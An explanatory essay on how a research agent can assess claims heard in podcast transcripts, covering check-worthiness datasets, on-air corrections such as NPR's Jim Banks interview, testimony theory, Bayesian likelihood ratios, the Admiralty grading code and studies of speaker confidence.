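The counts for the uncheckable categories add up to 1,422, not 1,660. Setty and Becker describe non-factual statements as the largest group, although its count of 326 is smaller than two of the others. A count of 564 would fix both problems, so 326 may well be a mistake.

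Nearly two thirds of the check-worthy sentences were numerical, which suggests that an agent short of time should look at the numbers first. But the sample is small and includes only items on which all three labellers agreed, which probably excluded many of the borderline sentences that an agent would find hardest.

The categories also suit a fact-checker better than a research agent. A restaurant owner who says "my first place closed after eight months" is describing a personal experience, but a business register could confirm it, and the owner may be the best available source on why it closed. An agent can record a prediction too, as evidence of what someone expected at the time. The Roosevelt example is a reminder that checking a quotation means checking who said it. (It was John F. Kennedy, in 1963.)

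The larger problem is that each label applies to a single sentence. "So what is it, half?" is a question, and "About that, yeah" has no factual content alone, so a classifier working sentence by sentence could discard both and lose the claim. Setty and Becker partly solve this with software that links pronouns to what they refer to, in batches of 50 utterances. That is enough to connect lines 1 to 4 of the restaurant conversation, but a correction nine minutes later would probably fall in another batch. An agent should therefore assemble the claim before deciding whether it can be checked.

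Automatic detection of check-worthy sentences was only moderately good in their test. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.57 on these sentences, and a smaller model trained on the podcast data had 0.45. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that were check-worthy with the share of check-worthy sentences that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The test contained only 24 check-worthy sentences, and both models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what a current agent would miss.

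### How much the surrounding dialogue helps

The most direct test of conversational context is MAD2, a set of 1,000 synthetic two-speaker dialogues. Chun and colleagues had Gemini write them around fact-checked political claims from a collection called LIAR. Half the claims are true and half are false, but Gemini did not see the ratings. The researchers varied how the claim came up (as a story about consequences, a casual rumour or an ironic dismissal) and how the speakers responded, from agreement to an unresolved argument. Another program then produced the voices.

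The resulting dataset has about ten hours of audio and 8,192 sentences, of which 1,230 are check-worthy. Each check-worthy sentence has the same label as the LIAR claim its dialogue was based on, so 537 are labeled true and 693 false. After removing sentences with poor transcription or alignment, the researchers used 1,131 of the check-worthy sentences in their experiments.

They trained small models to predict the label from the automatic transcript, the audio, or both, and measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

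| What the model received | Text only | Audio only | Text and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.746 | 0.651 | 0.727 |
| The claim and two sentences before it | 0.779 | 0.713 | 0.779 |
| The claim and two sentences on each side | 0.780 | 0.686 | 0.765 |
| The full dialogue | 0.819 | 0.784 | 0.839 |

When the model used only text, giving it the full dialogue raised the AUC from 0.746 to 0.819, so it ranked a true and a false claim in the wrong order about 18 times in 100 instead of 25. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random divisions of the data, and the gain was statistically significant in two.

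Adding audio gave no consistent or significant gain over text alone. It lowered the average AUC in four of the six settings tested, and the 0.02 improvement with the full dialogue could easily be chance. With the full dialogue, the audio-only model did worst on the ironic dismissals, where a voice might be expected to help most. Synthetic voices may not convey irony well, so this is weak evidence about real speech.

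The text result does not prove that context reveals what a claim means, because the models retrieve no evidence and can only judge truth from how people in the dialogue talk. Gemini may have recognised some of the false claims and written more convincing doubters for them, and a model could learn that pattern without understanding the claim. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the writing and the synthetic voices may both correlate with the labels.

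Because the labels are inherited, if one speaker repeats a false claim and the other correctly denies it, a check-worthy denial is also labeled "false". The dialogues average only eight sentences and 36 seconds, so MAD2 cannot test whether a model connects a claim with a correction made several minutes later.

In the position paper, the same researchers shuffled the other turns in each dialogue while leaving the words unchanged. The AUC with the full dialogue fell only slightly, from 0.792 to 0.778, and was still higher than with just the 15 seconds before the claim in their proper order (0.741). In this test, the amount of conversation mattered more than its order.

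*TRILOGUE* (Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that avoids the inherited labels. It contains nearly 12,000 podcast-style dialogues in English, Russian and Kazakh, generated from news articles, and a model labelled each turn against the original article. In English, the F1 score for detecting false claims was 72.3 out of 100 with the claim alone, 80.3 with the full dialogue, and 88.5 with the claim and sentences retrieved from the article instead of the dialogue. On this evidence, context helps but does not replace checking the claim against a source.

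More context did not always help. In Russian, three turns on each side of the claim scored slightly higher than the full dialogue. TRILOGUE also seems far denser in claims than real podcasts. About 70 percent of its English turns are check-worthy, compared with 15 percent of the sentences in Setty and Becker's episodes, although a turn can contain several sentences.

### A correction at the end of the programme

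NPR's *Republican Rep. Jim Banks Discusses The Latest Impeachment Inquiry Developments* (2019) is the transcript of a live interview on 2 October 2019 with Jim Banks, a Republican congressman, about the impeachment inquiry into President Trump. Banks described a New York Times story, published that day, about the whistleblower whose complaint had led to the inquiry. He said the whistleblower had come to Adam Schiff, the Democratic chair of the House Intelligence Committee, that Schiff had lied about this, and that Schiff was "part of orchestrating the whistleblower account to begin with". He repeated the accusation in his last full answer.

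The Times had not reported that Schiff orchestrated anything. The host, Michel Martin, did not challenge the statement on air. The story had been online for only about an hour, according to *Setting The Record Straight After A Live Interview*, a column by NPR's public editor, Elizabeth Jensen. When NPR rebroadcast the interview for later time zones, Martin added a note at the very end saying that Banks "did not accurately describe The New York Times reporting". She also cited a spokesman who had told the newspaper that Schiff never saw any part of the complaint.

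Jensen argued that NPR should have cut the false statement from the rebroadcast or put the correction next to it. An NPR executive replied that interrupting the interview with corrections would make it incoherent. For a research agent, cutting the statement would be worse than the note at the end, because it would remove the evidence that Banks said it. A correction next to the statement would keep that evidence and be much harder to miss.

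Many search systems divide transcripts into short passages and return only the ones that match a query. *TREC 2020 Podcasts Track Overview* (Jones, Carterette and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 podcast search competition in which the passages were two minutes long and averaged 340 words. A new passage started every minute, so neighbouring passages overlapped by half.

Dividing the Banks transcript of about 1,000 words this way gives six passages. The accusation first appears in passages 1 and 2, and Martin's note appears only in passages 5 and 6, roughly 675 words later. An agent that searches for "Schiff whistleblower New York Times" and receives passage 1 would find a congressman describing a newspaper story, with no sign that the description is wrong. If it received passage 5, it would see Banks repeat the accusation, followed by Martin's note.

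Overlap between passages keeps a sentence on a boundary intact, but it does not help with a correction several minutes away. A better search query may also miss the correction, because the restaurant owner's words, "it's five years, not one", mention neither restaurants nor failure. Jones and colleagues describe earlier work on oral-history interviews in which speakers often didn't name what they were discussing, so searches for those names missed relevant talk.

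The simplest precaution is to fetch the whole transcript before using a retrieved passage. This takes almost no effort for an interview as short as this one. A three-hour podcast may have more than 30,000 words, and an agent that cannot read all of it should at least read the closing minutes and search the episode for the names in the claim and for phrases such as "sorry", "I misspoke" and "we must note". Martin's note was not labelled as a correction, so searching for "correction" would have missed it.

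The builder of the search index can also attach each correction to the statement it corrects. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested this on AI assistants' memory, using facts that later change, such as a meeting time. When the memory did not link new values to old ones, 70.3 percent of the prompts it produced contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. With correct links, none of the 1,200 prompts did. The researchers deliberately revised most of the facts, so the problem would be less common in ordinary use.

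The hard part is making the links correctly. When the researchers removed one link in five, 37 percent of prompts contained an outdated value. When they pointed one link in five to the wrong fact, 22.5 percent of prompts lost the current value. In more natural conversations, with no list of topics supplied in advance, the language models they tested found at most 6.2 percent of the links. The memory experiments did not involve podcasts, but an agent could easily make the same mistake with one. If the restaurant owner had also said that half the staff left within a year, an agent might attach "five years, not one" to the claim about staff.

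A correction does not necessarily refute the whole statement, either. Banks made at least three claims, and they need separate records. The whistleblower had approached a committee aide, who told Schiff some of what the whistleblower had said. McCarthy's (2019) PolitiFact fact-check, *Adam Schiff's false claim that 'we have not spoken directly'*, rated Schiff's earlier denial of contact false. But PolitiFact also gave a "false" rating to the claim that Schiff helped write the complaint, which is close to what Banks meant by "orchestrating". An agent that read Martin's note as rejecting the whole statement would be wrong about the contact.

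Some corrections appear online but not in the programme. In NPR's *Airing The Dirty Laundry* (2017), Jensen counted about 100 stories that year with corrections on their transcript pages, but found only two corrections that NPR's main news programmes had broadcast. One guest had said that 82 percent of UK voters chose Brexit, and the web page corrected this to 52 percent. An agent that makes its own transcript from the audio would miss that correction, so it should also check the publisher's page. PBS's *Be Transparent About Corrections* requires corrections to be "abundantly clear to the audience", but many podcasts have no such rule.

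Even the publisher's page for an interview may not show every correction. NPR once corrected an interview about Gina Haspel, then the nominee to lead the CIA, in a separate segment two days later. Jensen also found that NPR sometimes removed mistakes between broadcasts without saying so, and kept no record of how often. Two agents could therefore read different versions of the same interview, which is a good reason to add the version and access date to the timestamp in the claim record.

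## How far a speaker's word should move belief

The restaurant owner in the previous section ended up claiming that about half of restaurants fail within five years. An agent that has recorded this claim knows what the owner said and roughly where the figure came from. It still has to decide how far the owner's word should move the estimate it had, before reading the transcript, of how likely the figure was to be true.

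### Whether trust needs a reason

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a listener needs a reason to believe a speaker, or may believe the speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. Almost everyone on both sides accepts that people learn from what others tell them. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) describes the dispute as being about how and when they do.

Hume argues in *Of Miracles* (1748) that all trust in witnesses comes from experience. People have usually found that reports match the facts, so they expect the next report to match too. Without that experience, he writes, we "should never repose the least confidence in human testimony". A listener should therefore have more confidence in the kinds of report that have nearly always proved right, and less when the witnesses are few, contradict each other or have a stake in what they say.

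Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. On the global version, the listener needs evidence that people in general mostly say true things, and this evidence can't itself come from testimony. Such evidence is hard to gather. To check what Alice said, a listener may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly whether Bill is reliable. Nobody has time to personally confirm more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history or medicine. The global version also treats all testimony alike. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends who are very reliable about their own taste in music and much less reliable about politics. For the same reason, an agent would get little use from a single reliability score for "podcasts".

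Thomas Reid, a contemporary critic of Hume, argued in 1764 that people are naturally disposed to believe what others say, and that this disposition is unlimited in children "until they meet with instances of deceit and falsehood". C. A. J. Coady developed this side of the argument in 1992, partly by pressing the objection about Alice and Bill. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a person may accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, without any evidence about the speaker, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

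Critics reply that this view licenses gullibility. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blog post on a random website, yet believing it seems irresponsible. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The person who finds it has no evidence against the report, but also no idea whether aliens write truthfully in their diaries.

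Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the presumptive right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". One argument for that right is that people gain knowledge from testimony even though they generally can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must be entitled to trust without confirmation. Fricker disputes the claim that listeners generally can't get this confirmation. She concedes that nobody could confirm the reliability of testimony in general from scratch, because infants acquire their language and most of their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. But a listener only needs evidence that this speaker is sincere and competent on the point at hand, and adults can often get it. She therefore expects a listener to monitor the speaker throughout for signs of insincerity or incompetence.

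Her position, local reductionism, has its own difficulties. Three-year-olds can't assess their parents' reliability, though they surely learn from them. If a traveller in a new country asks a stranger the way to the hotel, the traveller seems entitled to believe the answer despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. And some psychological evidence suggests that people are poor at telling when a particular statement is false, so a rule that relies on monitoring could leave them with much less knowledge than they think they have.

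These objections matter less for a research agent than for people because an agent, unlike a three-year-old, usually brings a great deal of background knowledge to a transcript. In the traveller's case, the context provides evidence even though the speaker is unknown, since locals generally know where the hotel is and have no reason to lie about it. Context provides evidence in podcasts too, so an agent can normally accept a guest's statement of where they work.

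The agent can't ask the guest "How do you know?", which is a real disadvantage. It also can't watch the guest's face, but this matters little if people are as bad at spotting falsehood as some psychologists think. It can still monitor the guest, though more slowly, by using documents that a listener in the room can't consult, such as the guest's other interviews or records of whether the guest ever worked at the company in question.

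An agent that followed Reid or Burge would often reach the same conclusion as one that followed Fricker. Some defenders of default trust require the listener to stay alert for reasons to doubt, and the agent always has a reason to doubt a statistic that someone recites from memory. The two approaches differ when the agent knows nothing about the speaker, and in that case Fricker's rule is safer. A search engine returns a transcript largely because its words match the query, so the agent's position is much more like that of someone reading a random blog than that of a traveller asking a local.

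Fricker also insists on separating the evidence a listener already has for a claim from the evidence the speaker's assertion adds. If an agent reads in a government table that half of new firms close within five years and then hears a guest say so, it has learned something about the guest, but it already had the figure from the table.

### The calculation in odds

Bayes' rule keeps the same two things apart and gives them numbers. In odds form it is:

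posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely the claim was before the speaker made it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it is false. A probability p equals odds of p / (1 − p), and odds of o equal a probability of o / (1 + o).

Suppose a logistics consultant says on a podcast that a certain retailer has scrapped its warehouse robots. Retailers seldom abandon such expensive equipment, so the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that the story is true, or odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If the story is true, the consultant might not have heard it or might not bring it up, so the agent puts the chance of the remark at 0.6. If the story is false, the consultant could still have picked up a rumour or confused two retailers, so the agent puts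 the chance of the remark at 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the probability that the story is true rises to 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.43.

So the remark has more than doubled the probability, but the story is still more likely false than true. The agent should take the consultant's remark into account but not report the story as fact.

Suppose the consultant instead appears on a show with a fact-checker who removes three quarters of false claims and no true ones. The chance that the audience hears the remark if it is false drops from 0.2 to 0.05, so the likelihood ratio becomes 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 12 = 3, or a probability of 0.75. Other starting points give quite different results.

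| Likelihood ratio | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.2 | Prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 76 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A claim that starts at a probability of 0.2 becomes as likely true as false when the likelihood ratio is 4. Hume expressed a similar idea when he wrote that no testimony establishes a miracle unless the testimony's falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. Stated in odds, his maxim also applies to ordinary claims. A listener should think a claim more likely true than false only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against it.

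The inputs are guesses. If the chance of the consultant repeating a false story were 0.1, the ratio would be 6 and the posterior 0.6. At 0.3, the ratio would be 2 and the posterior 0.33. An agent can try several plausible values to see whether its conclusion depends on them, as it does here.

How the agent found the remark also matters. Suppose 100 podcasts discuss the retailer, and each would independently mention the robot story with probability 0.06 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false. For any one show chosen in advance, the ratio is again 3. But an agent that searches all 100 and learns only that at least one mentions the story has almost no new evidence. The chance of at least one mention is 99.8 percent if the story is true and 86.7 percent if it is false, so the ratio is 1.15 and the probability rises only from 0.2 to 0.22. An agent that searches for someone who has said a particular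 thing is especially likely to end up with such weak evidence.

### Lottery numbers and spoken figures

An ordinary witness can be enough to make a claim with a low prior believable. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes died, used lotteries to make this point against Hume in the 1760s. Any particular ticket is very unlikely to win, yet people sensibly believe a newspaper that prints the winning number.

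Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets, and a reporter who gives the right number 99 percent of the time announces that ticket 4,721 won. If that ticket did win, the chance of this announcement was 0.99. If another ticket won, the reporter had a 0.01 chance of making a mistake and, if mistakes are spread evenly, a 1 in 9,999 chance of then naming 4,721. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ (0.01 ÷ 9,999), or about 990,000. The prior odds were 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds are 99 to 1. An agent should therefore be 99 percent confident in the report, which matches the reporter's reliability. The low prior odds cancel out because a mistaken report had only a 1 in 9,999 chance of naming this ticket.

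Laplace (1814), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, works through the same problem with a draw from 1,000 numbers and a witness who deceives one time in ten. If false reports are spread evenly over the other numbers, the probability that the announced number was drawn is 9/10. If the witness has bet on that number, and a false report would therefore name it one time in nine, the probability falls to 9/120, or 7.5 percent.

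This can happen without a bet. In another of his examples, an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces that someone has drawn the white ball. Since the urn holds only two colors, any false report about a black ball has to be "white". The probability that the ball was white is only 9/1,008, less than 1 percent.

Speakers who get a figure wrong often give the same wrong answer. People who don't remember a rate, for example, may well say "half". Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 1 to 100, and a speaker gets it right nine times in ten but says "half" in a third of the cases where they are wrong. The chance that the rate is 50 and the speaker says so is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The chance that the rate is something else and the speaker says "half" is 0.99 × 0.1 × ⅓ = 0.033. So although this speaker is usually right, when they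 say "half" the figure is right only 0.009 ÷ 0.042, or 21 percent, of the time.

Transcription errors also cluster on similar-sounding words, such as "fifteen" and "fifty". If the two values are equally plausible beforehand and the software confuses them equally often in both directions, a "fifty" from software that is right 99 percent of the time still deserves 99 percent belief. It deserves less if "fifteen" was much more plausible to begin with.

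In the hospital case from earlier, the transcript had the director of nursing saying that fifty percent of the nurses left last year. Suppose the agent thinks, from what it knows of other hospitals, that the director was 30 times as likely to say "fifteen" as "fifty", and consider only those two possibilities. Suppose also that the software gets 1 percent of figures wrong. If its errors spread evenly over the 99 wrong percentages, the likelihood ratio in favour of "fifty" is 0.99 ÷ (0.01 ÷ 99) = 9,801, and the posterior odds are about 327 to 1. If every wrongly transcribed "fifteen" comes out as "fifty", the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, and the odds are only 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77 percent. If the error rate in that second case is 5 percent instead, the ratio is 19, and "fifteen" is more likely than "fifty".

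### Where the ratio comes from

An agent can rarely measure a likelihood ratio, but it can find evidence about whether the ratio is large or small. Most of this evidence is about the denominator, the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were false.

First-hand access greatly lowers that chance. If the restaurant owner says "my first place closed after eight months", the owner is unlikely to be badly wrong about it, but could easily be wrong about the national failure rate. The agent should therefore assign a ratio to each combination of speaker and claim. A single speaker may deserve a ratio of 50 for one sentence and 2 for the next.

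Competence is also specific to a field. Brookings' *Audible reckoning* (2023), a study of US political podcasts, describes two hosts with backgrounds in evolutionary biology who built a wide audience for their advice on COVID-19 and repeated unproven claims about preventing it with ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine. A doctorate in a neighbouring field is some evidence that a person can read a medical paper, but much weaker evidence that they are right about a drug.

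In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. An agent that doesn't know the field is in the novice's position. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: how the experts argue against each other, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their expertise (including their credentials), what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. He was wary of judging by argument, since the expert who replies more quickly and smoothly may just be the better debater. A podcast with one guest provides even less evidence, because nobody argues the other side.

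Goldman thought that past success might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. A novice who can't follow the astronomy behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. An agent can do the same with old episodes by checking a guest's 2023 predictions against what happened. Fricker also allows that a speaker's record of independently confirmed accuracy supports trust in statements the listener can't check.

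A speaker's record of being right is easy to misread if the agent ignores how likely the statements were beforehand. Suppose that 90 percent of a guest's checkable statements turned out to be true. If the agent would have given each one a 50 percent chance beforehand, the guest's word raised the odds from 1 to 9, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the agent would have given each one an 80 percent chance, the odds rose from 4 to 9, a ratio of only 2.25. For a new claim with a prior of 0.2, the first ratio gives a probability of 0.69 and the second gives 0.36. A politician's page on a fact-checking site can make the politician look less reliable than they are, because fact-checkers tend to pick statements that already look doubtful.

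The show's fact-checking multiplies the ratio, as in the consultant's case, but only if the checker looked at this kind of claim. If the checker confirmed names and dates but not the guest's industry gossip, the checking gives no added reason to believe the story about the robots.

Statements against the speaker's interest can be very strong evidence even when they are rare. A chief executive may have only a 5 percent chance of admitting a fault that exists and a 0.1 percent chance of admitting one that doesn't. The admission is then 50 times as likely if the fault exists, which is enough to raise the probability of the fault from 0.2 to about 0.93. US hearsay law has an exception for such statements when the speaker is unavailable to testify, on the theory that people don't usually damage themselves with a falsehood. The agent has to be sure that the admission really is damaging, which a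 statement like "We grew too fast" seldom is.

A ratio can also fall below 1. In Laplace's example, an urn holds two numbers, and a witness who is right only four times in ten announces which one was drawn. The announcement lowers that number's probability from 0.5 to 0.4. Few podcast guests are this reliably wrong. What most bad sources say has little connection with the truth, so the ratio is close to 1 and the agent should barely change its estimate.

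### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services use a simpler scheme for the same problem. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the start of the Second World War and NATO later adopted, rates each report with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
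| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Any letter can go with any number. A usually reliable engineer who passes on an implausible rumour would get B4, and a habitual exaggerator whose claim matches the official figures could get D1. An unknown guest with a claim that nobody can check would get F6. The guest gets an F rather than an E because the agent has no evidence that the guest is unreliable.

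The letter grade roughly corresponds to the likelihood ratio. The number grade is harder to classify, because "confirmed by other sources" describes the evidence for a claim, while "improbable" could describe how likely the claim seemed before any evidence came in. The code also has no formula for combining the two grades.

Users have trouble rating a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information. In a 1968 US Army study, Baker and colleagues looked at the grades that intelligence staff gave to reports in a field exercise, and the large majority were matching pairs such as B2 and C3. Some matching is expected because reliable sources supply more true information, but this much suggests that many users based both grades on one overall impression.

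Readers also have trouble with mismatched grades. In 2023, David Mandel and colleagues reported two experiments in which 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts estimated how likely information was to be accurate from its pair of grades. The more the two grades conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent each analyst was when the same pair came up again. The samples were small, but the results concern mismatched pairs such as B4 and D1, which are the reason the code has two grades.

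An agent could give the speaker a letter grade, based on their job, record and access to the facts, before it looks at the claim. This would reduce the risk of counting the claim's improbability twice, which happens when the agent marks the speaker down because the claim sounds unlikely and then marks the claim down for the same reason. The grade should also be specific to the topic. A restaurant owner might get a B on their own three restaurants and a D or an F on the national restaurant trade.

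### How often podcasts get things wrong

An agent that knows nothing about a speaker may want to start from how often similar speakers are wrong. Valerie Wirtschafter tried to measure something like this for the Brookings study. The sample of 79 series and 36,603 episodes came from Apple's top 100 podcast lists in November 2020 and April 2021, plus political shows that Apple recommended alongside them. Data collection ended in January 2022, so the results are now a historical base rate.

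Software compared the transcripts with 17,061 fact-checks from PolitiFact and Snopes, and searched the transcripts for 184 terms related to election fraud or the pandemic. At least two people then read each match to decide whether the show was sharing the claim or refuting it, and a third decided the 3 percent of cases where they disagreed. An episode counted if the host endorsed a false or unsubstantiated claim, shared it approvingly or let a guest make it unchallenged.

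Wirtschafter found such claims in 1,863 episodes, about one in twenty, and in 56 of the 79 series (71 percent, though the study's summary gives "nearly 70%"). The rate varied widely between series and over time. Ten series accounted for more than 60 percent of the flagged claims, and 23 had none. On *Bannon's War Room*, close to 20 percent of episodes had at least one. The share of episodes with election-fraud claims rose from 3 percent in the weeks before the 2020 US election to more than 28 percent between the election and 6 January 2021.

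The partisan split was wide, but the best-known ratio for it is easy to misread. Shows shared false claims by conservative public figures 681 times and false claims by liberal ones 16 times. Conservative figures had also made nearly four times as many of the fact-checked statements that came up on the shows (928 against 254), so Wirtschafter multiplied the 16 by four, which gave a ratio of about 11 to 1. Brookings describes this in one place as conservative podcasters being 11 times more likely than liberal ones to share false claims. The ratio compares the public figures whose claims the hosts repeated, although conservative hosts did most of the repeating.

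The 11-to-1 figure also doesn't adjust for how much more of the sample came from conservative hosts. They had nearly twice as many series as liberal hosts and averaged 620 episodes per series, compared with 275. It would also be unsafe to treat an individual conservative host as unreliable because of the average. Ben Shapiro, a conservative, directly refuted false claims in nearly 50 episodes, more than any other host in the study.

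Another objection is that fact-checkers have no systematic method for choosing which statements to check, as Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in 2013. Multiplying by four adjusts for the number of statements from each side, but not for a tendency to pick one side's weaker statements. The reply is that it would take a lot of bias to explain away a gap this large. That seems right about the direction of the result, but less so about its size.

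The overall rate is probably too low, because the method could only find claims that resembled an existing fact-check or contained one of the chosen terms, and transcription errors would have hidden some of those. Two choices could make it too high. The count includes claims that lacked evidence at the time, some of which may have found support later, and it treats a host's silence as sharing the claim.

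An earlier analysis shows how much the estimate depends on the method. In Brookings' *The challenge of detecting misinformation in podcasting* (2021), Wirtschafter matched more than 8,000 episodes by machine against PolitiFact's fact-checks alone and flagged over a tenth as containing potentially false information. That is about twice the later study's rate, even though the earlier analysis used fewer fact-checks. The samples were different, so the later study's human review may explain only part of the drop. But a machine that matches words will readily flag a host who quotes a falsehood to attack it.

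None of these figures is the chance that a given claim is false. An hour of conversation has around 10,000 words and could easily contain 100 checkable claims. If each had the same independent chance p of being a flagged falsehood, the share of episodes with at least one would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For that to equal 5.1 percent, p would have to be about 0.0005, or one claim in 1,900. Nobody checked the other claims, so this doesn't show that podcast guests are right 99.95 percent of the time. A high rate of episodes with falsehoods is also compatible with a fairly low rate of false claims. Under the same assumptions, if only one claim in 100 were false, 63 percent of episodes would contain at least one falsehood.

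Reviewers who look for errors directly can find many more than those who rely on matches to old fact-checks. In December 2024, a BBC World Service investigation of 15 health episodes of *The Diary of a CEO* found an average of 14 harmful claims per episode that went against extensive scientific evidence. The BBC chose a single show and a topic where it expected problems, so its figure, like the one-in-twenty figure, is not a general rate.

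An agent could misuse even a good rate per claim in the odds calculation. Suppose it knew that 90 percent of the checkable claims on some show were true. That rate already accounts for the fact that someone on the show made the claim. If the agent used 0.9 as its prior and then multiplied the odds by 3 because a guest said so, it would get 0.96 and would count the guest's word twice. It should start from 0.9 and adjust only for what sets this claim apart from the others on the show, such as a guest with unusually good access or a figure that doesn't fit anything else the agent knows.

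## Confident delivery and precise figures

Two guests can make the same claim with very different confidence. One says, "Half of restaurants close within five years, no question about it." The other says, "I think it's about half, but I'd have to check." If they otherwise seem equally well informed, an agent has to decide whether to believe the first one more.

In a transcript, confidence shows only in the wording, such as "definitely", a missing "I think" or an exact figure. A recording also includes the speaker's voice, though audio did not consistently improve on text in the synthetic dialogues described earlier.

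### When confidence is evidence

People often know how much they know. Someone who looked up a figure this morning is usually surer of it than someone who half remembers it from a conference, and sounds surer too. Psychologists call the listener's side of this the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident speaker knows more and is right more often. It works fairly well when both people want the right answer. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) studied pairs in which one member had stronger evidence than the other, and found that this member typically suggested an answer first. (That cue is useless on a podcast, where the guest's job is to answer.)

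Confidence is more informative when mistakes are discovered quickly and have consequences for the speaker. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that US weather forecasters' rain probabilities quite closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters and the public learn the next day whether it rained. A chief executive who states the company's revenue on an earnings call has a legal reason to be careful.

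Podcast producers like guests who sound sure of themselves, and a guest who gets a figure wrong may never hear about it. An author giving the fortieth interview of a book tour will deliver every number smoothly, including any they have misremembered. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that many professional advisers earn their money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

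In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Journalists may prefer confident experts, or attention may make experts more confident. Either way, an agent that finds its experts through broadcast interviews will tend to find the overconfident ones. But Tetlock's experts were forecasting political and economic events, so the result is weaker evidence about a guest who describes their own work.

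### What listeners do with confidence

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) describes a version with 24 stocks, in which both advisers got the same number right. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. They also tended to think this adviser knew more and had been right more often.

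A calculation shows why that is a poor choice. Suppose each adviser picks the right direction for 17 of the 24 stocks, one always with 70 percent confidence and the other always with 95 percent. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if not. Lower is better. The first adviser scores 0.207 and the second 0.265. The overconfident adviser therefore does worse than someone who knows nothing and always says 50 percent, who would score 0.25.

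Listeners are less impressed by confidence once they see the speaker make mistakes. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues gave people written cases about eyewitnesses. An error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and afterwards a less confident witness who had also made an error could seem more credible.

Sah and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results. In their first experiment, 184 participants guessed people's weights from photographs, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The adviser was either about 95 percent or about 30 percent sure, and was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five. They rated the confident adviser as more credible than the unsure one when the adviser had been accurate (4.00 versus 3.67 out of 5),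 but less credible when the adviser had been inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84).

The researchers also measured how far participants moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 180 and changes to 170 has moved 20 of the 30 pounds, or 0.67 of the way. In the first experiment, participants moved further towards the advice when the adviser was accurate (0.84) than when the adviser was inaccurate (0.54), and the adviser's confidence had no clear effect.

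In the second experiment, with 377 participants, one group never learned the true weights, which is closer to the position of someone reading a transcript. They moved 0.93 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.60 towards an unsure one, and whether the adviser was right made no difference. Another group could give up a lottery ticket to find out how accurate the adviser had been. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53 percent did so at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. An agent with a limited number of searches could easily make the same mistake by checking the claims guests hedged and accepting the ones they stated flatly.

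### Exact numbers

Listeners also take an exact figure as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues. In one, 187 undergraduates judged people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" more confident than people who gave answers like "2,600 miles". In the other, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items using suggestions from an audience, and preferred to keep taking advice from people who had said "$63" over those who had said "$60".

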